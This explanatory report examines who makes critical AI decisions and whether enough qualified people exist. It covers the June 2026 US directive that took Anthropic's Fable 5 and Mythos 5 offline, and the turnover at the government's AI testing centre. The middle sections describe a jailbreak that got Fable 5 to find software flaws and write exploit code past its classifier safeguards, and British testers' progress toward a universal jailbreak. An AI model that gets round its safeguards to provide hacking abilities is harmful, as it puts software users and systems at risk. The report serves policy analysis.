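# Who Will Make the Critical Decisions About AI, and Are There Enough Qualified People?

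## Which decisions are critical, who makes them, and what makes a person qualified

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are computer systems trained on very large amounts of text and other data to write, program, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build most frontier models, which are the most capable general models at any given time. A fairly small number of people in these companies, in governments and in the organisations that use AI decide what happens to the models next. A critical AI decision is a choice to train, release, restrict, withdraw or rely on an AI system where an error could cause large or lasting harm. The decision-maker is the person or body with the power to make that choice, rather than just advise on it.

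The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records at prediction) on the chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the routes to such an event. An infrastructure error of that kind can happen only if somebody at a utility or a hospital has trusted the system, so people far from any AI laboratory make some of the critical decisions.

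### Four kinds of decision

A decision to train commits a company to building a more capable model or continuing with one it has begun. Anthropic has a written rule that bears on this decision in its safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs before further development or release. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version in force since July 2026, which includes a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic meets the threshold when its models' capabilities advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI plausibly explains the difference. The company stated in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, read her colleagues' investigation of Anthropic and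 concluded that the company seemed to have crossed it already, but Anthropic's leadership is responsible for applying the rule.

A release decision determines whether a model becomes available to customers or the public. Anthropic, for example, voluntarily withheld its Mythos model.

A decision to restrict or withdraw a model comes after its release. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

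Whoever deploys an AI system decides whether to rely on it. For example, a hospital decides whether to let software set drug doses, and a grid operator decides whether to let software balance the load.

| Decision | In AI companies | In governments | In organisations that use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Chief executive and board, applying the company's own safety framework | Mostly indirect power, such as export controls on chips | None |
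| Release | Chief executive and board, after internal tests | Officials may test a model, often only if the company agrees; legal power to block differs by country | None, beyond declining to buy |
| Restrict or withdraw | Executives can pull their own model or cut off a customer | Ministers and regulators, where the law gives them the power | Managers can stop using a system |
| Rely on | Heads of research and engineering, for the company's own work | Agency heads and chief AI officers (the officials responsible for how an organisation uses AI) | Executives, chief AI officers and heads of department |

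Companies hold most of the power early in a model's life, and governments mostly get involved later. That order matters because some releases are irreversible. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, anyone can keep a copy, and no directive will get those copies back.

Governments may gain more say over releases. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The June directive came shortly after the survey closed and did not count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released both models. Respondents who expected an early date pointed to enforcement powers under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which were due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected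 a late date argued that companies' voluntary restraint takes the place of state action, and that governments tend to regulate how people use a technology rather than whether a company may release it. If these respondents are right, company executives will keep making release decisions for some years.

### What "qualified" means

A qualified decision-maker knows enough to judge the evidence, is independent enough to act on it, and is willing to answer for the result. A person can meet any two of these conditions without meeting the third.

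Suppose a hospital group is deciding whether an AI system may set drug doses without a pharmacist checking each order. The supplier reports that the system agreed with the pharmacists on 19,920 of 20,000 past orders. The other 80 might be trivial rounding differences or might include tenfold overdoses for infants. The chair of the board has no stake in the supplier and will have to face the inquest if a patient dies, but has never read a test report and does not think to ask about the 80. The head of digital services would ask, and she signs the approval, but her bonus depends on the system going live by April. An outside statistician knows what to ask and gains nothing either way, but his contract ends before the system starts, so he will not have to answer for the results.

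The hospital could put all of them in one room, as many organisations do in some form, but somebody still has to sign off on the decision. That person needs to know enough to notice when nobody has looked at the 80 orders and to choose sensibly between advisers who disagree. They do not have to be the best statistician present, but they need this knowledge themselves because an expert adviser cannot supply it for them.

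A hearing in Canada's parliament on 2 February 2026 gives a small example of how much gets lost between advisers and officials. Three AI experts testified by video to a House of Commons committee, with five minutes each for an opening statement. David Krueger, who teaches machine learning at the University of Montreal, was partway through listing what outsiders need to know about a model when the member who had asked the question cut him off, because she had six minutes in all and another witness to get to (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). Most officials can give their advisers more time than that, but their time is also limited.

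Krueger's (2026) testimony to the committee implies that even a person with the right training may lack the knowledge to judge an AI system, because the company has not shown them the evidence. He said that perhaps five years earlier, AI companies published most of their research, so researchers everywhere understood how the most advanced systems worked and could audit them better. The companies no longer do this. He wanted independent experts to be able to test the finished model and also to see how the company developed it, what data and training methods it used, and how it monitors the model in use.

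### Four things "not enough people" can mean

Complaints about a shortage of qualified people run together several situations which call for different evidence and different remedies.

- Posts stand vacant at the pay on offer. Job advertisements, the time it takes to fill a post and the number of candidates who decline an offer all show this fairly directly, although estimates for whole fields, such as computer security, depend heavily on how the estimator counts.
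- Weaker candidates fill the posts. Vacancy figures look healthy in this case. The evidence has to come from comparing what the post demands with what its holder has done before, from how the organisation made the appointment, and from reviews of decisions that went wrong.
- Nobody created the posts. An agency with ten posts and ten people in them reports no vacancies even if its legal duties would take forty people to carry out. To see the gap one has to compare duties with staff, or compare the agency with bodies that do similar work in aviation or medicines.
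- Able people are there but hold no power. The evidence is a paper trail: advice that reached the decision-maker and went unheeded, or experts whom nobody consulted. Resignations can be a sign of it too, though people leave for many reasons.

An organisation that has experts but gives them no power does not strictly have a shortage of people, even if its decisions look as bad from outside as those of an organisation that does. Higher pay would not solve its problem. It might help a lot at an agency with vacant posts, but it would improve weak appointments only if the people making them wanted better candidates.

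### Rival explanations

Pay is the most obvious explanation for why governments have less AI talent than the big AI companies. At the Canadian hearing, the Liberal member Linda Lapointe asked what public investment would do most to reduce the gap between them. Krueger replied that there was a "huge imbalance" of talent and that one reason was the companies' much higher salaries. Investors fund those salaries because they expect the companies to build AI that can take over most human work and earn trillions of dollars from it. A government that tried to match the pay would be competing with investors who expect that return. Krueger at most partly supports the view that money is the problem. He thought the imbalance would take a long time to correct, and he would first regulate the companies more seriously and hold them to account.

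There may instead be too few able people anywhere, in which case each employer that hires one leaves fewer for the others. Part of Krueger's testimony gives this some support, though he did not draw the conclusion himself. He recalled that for most of his time in the field, which he entered after 2012, researchers treated the risk of human extinction from AI as taboo and feared for their careers if they raised it. If that is accurate, few people anywhere can have worked on the most severe risks for long. But this is one researcher's recollection, and it is little evidence about the supply of people for more ordinary work, such as checking a hospital's dosing system.

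The other two witnesses came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and both emphasized authority. Max Tegmark, its chair, compared AI with food. A health inspector who finds rats in a café kitchen can stop the café from selling sandwiches, but if the owner said he would release a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) instead, the inspector, however competent, would have no authority to stop him. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, asked for an independent authority to test AI systems before companies may sell them.

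Aguirre also made the clearest case to the committee that incentives are at fault. He said that the drive to capture as much of the market as quickly as possible had shaped the spread of social media and was now shaping AI. A better-qualified executive under the same pressure might well release the same model on the same day. Aguirre added that pharmaceutical companies also want as much profit as they can get, but still have to prove that a drug is safe and effective. His scheme would likewise keep the incentive and have an outside authority limit its effects.

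All three witnesses want to halt or prohibit the development of superintelligence, so a diagnosis that leads to regulation supports their position. Tegmark's comparison is also out of date, at least for the United States, where the government showed four months later that it could cut off access to a model. The explanations predict different results, and checking those predictions is more useful than asking which witness to believe. If the main problem is pay, agencies that raise it should fill their posts with better-qualified people. If it is a lack of authority, even fully staffed, expert teams will change few decisions. If it is incentives, decisions will stay much the same even when different people make them.

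### How much time there is

How to find better decision-makers depends a good deal on when the hardest decisions arrive, and forecasts differ by more than twenty years.

The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters known for a 2025 scenario called "AI 2027", has one of the shortest AI timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI and no human researchers than the best human team in the world and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

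Their main evidence is the METR investigation that Cotra discussed. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Their forecasts change quickly and could move back. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo had already brought forward his median date for AI that fully replaces a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months.

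Tadepalli (2026), who had largely endorsed METR's findings, replied directly to the group in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He argues that evidence of faster AI research is not evidence that AI will soon surpass experts in other fields, where data may be much harder to collect. He also questions how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Anthropic has probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments, and in one model of AI progress, doubling that power relative to trend multiplies the overall pace by 1.24 with no extra help from AI. Finally, he challenges the assumption in his own earlier analysis that AI makes researchers seven times faster, which would imply that Anthropic would sooner dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, and their answers imply a figure of about 1.3. The comparison is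 inexact because OpenAI asked about going back to an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than to no AI at all, and Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) forecasts much slower progress. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' was 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's November report.

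Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have been more accurate, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. However, accuracy over 18 months is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts about 2050 will be.

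If the short forecast is right, people who are already in their posts, or one appointment away from them, will make most of the critical decisions. A student who starts a four-year doctorate in autumn 2027 finishes in 2031, and senior people take longer to train. The changes that could help in time rearrange existing people and powers. For example, an agency can give its own experts authority to block a release, or a company can let outsiders see its evidence. By definition, a company would also rely on the superhuman AI researcher more than on its whole research staff, and the executives who decide how far to trust it may consult nobody outside the company.

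On the slower forecast, someone aged 16 in 2026 will be 40 at the median date for AGI, which leaves time for degree courses, career ladders and new agencies. But companies, governments and hospitals will still face critical decisions over the next ten years, even with the models they already have. If Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is right, qualified people will remain necessary even as AI takes over whole tasks. He and Sayash Kapoor wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which treats AI as a transformative technology of the same order as electricity rather than as a separate species. Narayanan expects people to keep the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He thinks this bottleneck is essential for staying in control, provided the process has enough points where someone who understands it can step in.

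Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He holds that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that to work, or if it fails when AI develops more slowly. By that standard, a government should not rely on new degree courses alone, nor should it fill its posts with experts on eighteen-month loans without training their successors.

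## The US order of June 2026 that took two AI models offline

The US Commerce Department's directive of 12 June 2026 applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. The department lifted the controls 18 days later. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US government had explicitly intervened to limit the release of a frontier model. Many of the people involved talked to reporters, mostly anonymously, so the public record is fairly full, but the two sides contradict each other on several important points.

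### From release to restoration

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic had released the first Mythos model in April to 12 technology and financial companies, and then to about 40 more, because it could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. The companies in this programme, Project Glasswing, were supposed to repair their own systems before hackers found the same flaws. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch.

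That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic they had found a jailbreak in Fable 5. A jailbreak is a way to make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. On Thursday 11 June, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

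Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, one of them told Axios. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat". A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Customers had lost access by about 10 p.m.

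Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington that Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June in a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed under export controls, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he wrote to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, that neither model needed a licence any longer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 1 July.

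### How the export-control letter worked

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls exports by publishing a rule for a type of product, which binds every exporter. It can also inform a single company by letter that it needs a licence for particular exports. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, explains the legal basis of the letter Anthropic received.

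Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the department to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. To use either power, the department had to treat the model as an item covered by export law and a customer's use of it over the internet as an export. It also applied the "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it, even if that person works in the United States. The licence requirement therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter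 to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter.

Several of these steps were new. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that letting a customer use software remotely is not an export if the customer never receives the technology or the source code. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think BIS doesn't already have it. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule, which names specific countries, to demand a licence for every foreigner. The firm accepted, however, that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". One of Anthropic's customers, a legal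 technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter.

When a company applies for an export licence, the departments of State, Defense and Energy review the application. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through this review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). One cabinet member could therefore restrict a model worldwide within a day of hearing about a problem with it, without any other department's agreement.

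### Who decided

Lutnick used his legal power, but he may not have been the most influential person involved. An article in the AI policy publication Transformer, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, attributes the decision to "a war of influence" among people with access to the president. It says they included David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Citing Politico, the article also names officials who gave their views when the White House first responded, including Kessler, cyber director Sean Cairncross, staff secretary Will Scharf, deputy chief of staff Richard Walters and presidential policy assistant Walker Barrett.

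Sacks is a venture capitalist who used to be President Trump's AI and cryptocurrency "czar" and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because AI-assisted attacks could damage the financial system. Accounts of the episode identify most of the others only by their posts, and only Cairncross's post is specifically about computer security. Their posts are weak evidence of what any of them knew. A Treasury Secretary with a good briefing can understand a jailbreak report well enough to act on it, and Bessent seems to have been open to new evidence, since he and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

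The National Security Agency (NSA), which has deep technical expertise, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. It was concerned about who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that Anthropic wanted to give access to Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. Other reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said that the company quickly cut off the firm's access when the government asked.

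This history may have mattered as much as the jailbreak. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that, according to a person familiar with the matter, suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the order. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised the subject in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls. According to a WIRED passage reproduced in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, the two problems together convinced the White House that it could not trust Anthropic to protect its most advanced technology. A contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had already damaged relations, though Sacks denied that it had played any part.

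### Two accounts of 12 June

Sacks argued the administration's case publicly. According to The Next Web (2026), he wrote that "a highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused to act on it. Other officials spoke anonymously to Fox Business for *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* and to Axios for *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic responded in statements and through people close to the company.

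| Point in dispute | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| The release of Fable 5 | An official told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway | The company says the government explicitly approved the release |
| First contact on 12 June | An official told Fox Business that the company said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach | A source close to the company denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |
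| The request to act | Sacks says the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he refused | A source close to the company says it never refused to fix anything, and that the first call contained no details, only a demand to withdraw the model within 90 minutes |
| The jailbreak itself | Officials told Herrera and Nolan's sources that it unlocked dangerous hacking abilities | The finding was narrow, and other public models could do the same |

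The two sides' accounts of the request to act may describe the same conversations. Anthropic's executives argued that the finding was minor and did not show a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, and officials who wanted the model withdrawn that afternoon could reasonably have taken this as a refusal. One person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

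Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. This is a fair criticism of how officials handled a demand with a 90-minute deadline, but the company had some information from other sources. Amazon had told it about the jailbreak directly, and by Friday night its staff had read a report that they believed was the basis of the order. They still had to guess whether it was the right report and whether the government knew anything more.

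Anthropic's claim of approval is harder to assess. A source close to the company first said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected, which is weaker than approval. There was also no formal approval process yet. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June asked agencies to set up a voluntary system for examining new models before release, but they had until August to put it into practice. Several people told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case.

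### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models.

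Anthropic also argued that the jailbreak had only unlocked behaviour that it blocks as a precaution. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as a minor jailbreak, which only unlocks requests within this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak gives the user one dangerous ability, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

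Outside specialists mostly agreed. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, had given technical advice on an international agreement that controls exports of arms and dual-use technology. After reading the research, which Anthropic had given her, she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had got the model to do routine defensive work that any useful security tool must be able to do. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security experts signed an open letter on 15 June asking the administration to "Free Fable". They wrote that Mythos-class models are good, but not uniquely so, at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the department had not acted against a comparable OpenAI product.

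In response to the comparison with other models, an administration official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar set by Mythos, so the others were not threats to national security. This is consistent with Anthropic's tests, which measured what Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable 5, while the official was worried about what someone might get out of it next. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for general release, so even a harmless breach could be a sign of more serious ones to come.

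The best public evidence for the official's worry came from Britain. Xander Davies leads the team that attacks models' safeguards at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models. He posted the team's results on the day of the release. Within a few hours, the team had a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions, and over two more days they extended it to a version that sometimes worked on multi-step tasks. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that he called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. His post is consistent with Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but it makes that statement less reassuring. There is no sign that the US officials relied on the British results, which would have made a stronger case than Amazon's.

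If officials wanted safeguards that nobody could ever bypass, as some press accounts suggested, Anthropic was right to object. It had said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible, and many AI security experts agree that all current models are open to some jailbreak. Such a standard would keep every frontier model off the market. The specific problem was fixable, however. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also refused harmless requests from programmers more often.

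### What the government's own testers did

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. Its testers seem to have examined the model days before the order, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the shutdown. Transformer concludes that CAISI played only a minor role and that its evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

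Kessler gave the House committee a different impression, saying that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was CAISI's job. He implied that the testers' work supported the order but didn't say what they had found.

The only public indication of what CAISI's researchers thought comes from Anthropic, which said they had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers already thought so on 12 June, Lutnick acted against the judgement of his own department's experts. But Anthropic published this at the end of June, after weeks of negotiation with the government, and did not say when the researchers had reached that view. The administration had also stopped CAISI from publishing its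 assessments that month, so outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account.

CAISI's small role was partly deliberate. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that President Trump's executive order of 2 June divided model testing among several security organisations, including the NSA, rather than giving CAISI the central role.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

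OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, went through a similar review, but before its release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI showed the model to the government and that officials asked the company to start with vetted partners only. OpenAI agreed, and in its announcement of 26 June it said it had shared the partners' names with the government and called the arrangement a "short-term step" towards wider availability within weeks. It also complained that reviews of this kind were not sustainable. Lutnick wanted to be sure that "all relevant parts of the government" had tested and approved the model, according to an Axios report quoted in *Fables*, a post on the blog Longer Ramblings. The administration later approved it, and according to Transformer, CAISI again had only a marginal role.

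This time the government did not need to send a letter. OpenAI was not legally required to cooperate, but it had just watched a competitor lose its two best models for two weeks. When a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. The GPT-5.6 review was better than the Anthropic order in one respect, because officials raised their concerns before millions of people had started using the model. It was no more transparent, since the government did not publish the tests the model had to pass or the names of the people who decided it had passed.

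### Knowledge, procedure or trust

The US government had people who could have judged Amazon's report. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI, and the NSA has its own experts. If Transformer's account is right, CAISI's experts were available but had little power, and hiring more of them would not have changed the result. The case that officials knew too little is also weaker than the open letter suggests, because the NSA had its own reasons for wanting controls.

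Neither side was well placed to settle the matter independently. Sacks had publicly accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" the previous October, and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours some export controls on AI, asked whether hostility to the company was driving the decision. Amodei was judging the seriousness of a flaw in his own company's product, and the company had filed to sell shares to the public days earlier. Their lack of independence is a good reason to give a body like CAISI a formal say in such decisions.

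Lutnick signed the order but gave no reasons in it. Kessler answered questions in Congress five weeks later but would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

The procedure was the clearest failure. Officials had a plausible warning about a powerful model and could not know on Friday afternoon how bad the problem was, so a short pause for Fable 5 was defensible. But they gave Anthropic 90 minutes and no details, and there was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. They also chose a legal instrument that shut out allied governments and, according to the British MP Tom Tugendhat, dozens of British hospitals and companies. Nor was a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards a reason to withdraw Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards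 and was available only to vetted partners.

Distrust of Anthropic probably explains much of this severity. Officials who trusted the company might have let it spend the weekend testing, and would have had less reason to include Mythos 5. If the suspicions about Chinese access were well founded, however, it made sense to include Mythos 5 and to use a rule about foreign military intelligence. The evidence for those suspicions is not public.

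CAISI's assessment from before 12 June, which matters most for judging the officials, is not public either. If the testers had warned that Fable 5's safeguards were weak, Lutnick's decision was better informed than his critics believe, and his main fault was concealing the reasons. If they had found the safeguards strong, he either overrode them or never asked for their findings.

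## Leadership and staff at the US government's AI testing centre

CAISI is a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Transformer reports that its technical staff have a reputation as some of the best in Washington. But CAISI has had three heads in 2026, and no company or federal agency has to act on its findings.

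### What the centre does and may not do

The Biden administration set up the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed it and gave it a new mandate, set out in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Its staff test what AI models can do, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. They compare American models with foreign ones, search foreign systems for backdoors (hidden ways in) and help to write voluntary standards. The centre is also supposed to be the industry's main contact in government and to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Staff who help a company through these last two tasks may find it harder to issue a damning report on its model.

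Testing depends on the company's consent, because CAISI cannot demand access to a model. Under a voluntary agreement, the company provides access, and the testers evaluate the model and send feedback. If they find something alarming, the company can still release the model. Companies also dealt with the old institute voluntarily, so the new mandate took away no binding powers. In May 2026 the department removed a section describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation.

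No statute defines the centre's duties. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists many tasks for it, but only as recommendations to agencies. The centre got its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026, when the president told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### Three heads in four months

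In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but replaced him four days later. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's account. Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall instead, and an official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, relays the Washington Post's report that Burns was forced out because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The two accounts are compatible, since the department never said why it changed its mind. If the Post is right, the department chose the head of a sensitive office without making sure the White House knew where he had last worked.

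Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a "supply chain risk" after the company refused it unrestricted use of its technology. There is a reasonable argument against putting somebody straight from a frontier company in charge of testing that company's models, but a past job at a frontier company cannot have been the whole objection, because Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, came from OpenAI. Most people with inside knowledge of frontier models gained it at a handful of companies, so excluding those who worked at whichever company is out of favour shrinks an already small pool of candidates.

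Fall had spent most of his career managing government science. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) lists posts at the Office of Naval Research, the Department of Energy, where he directed the Office of Science, and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. On 20 July, the Commerce Department confirmed that he had resigned after three months as director. A department official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That is possible, but in April a spokesman had called Fall "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, without suggesting that the appointment was temporary. Fall himself does not appear to have given a reason for leaving.

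Arvind Raman, who had been director of NIST only since 30 June, became acting head of CAISI. He was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University. According to ANSI (2026), the American standards body, his research covers atomic force microscopy, human biomechanics and electronics manufacturing. He is an accomplished scientist, but his field is not closely related to testing AI models. He also has a much larger organisation to run. CAISI's $10 million a year from Congress is less than 1% of the roughly $1.1 billion that pays for the core work of NIST's six laboratories.

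In July the department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", and Raman had already been reviewing candidates. The post was still vacant almost sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. No pay figure or count of applicants is public, so it is unclear whether candidates are declining the job or the administration cannot agree on a candidate. But anyone considering the job knows that the White House overruled the department's first choice within a week.

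### The halt to published evaluations

CAISI used to publish some of its findings, including comparisons of Chinese and American models and a study of security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The administration stopped this in June. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction.

The administration has not publicly explained its reasons, but the timing suggests a link to the executive order of 2 June. The order told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a system would help attackers, and that danger would justify withholding methods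 and examples. It is a weaker reason to withhold a test score or a general conclusion, and weaker still to withhold a comparison of a Chinese model with American ones.

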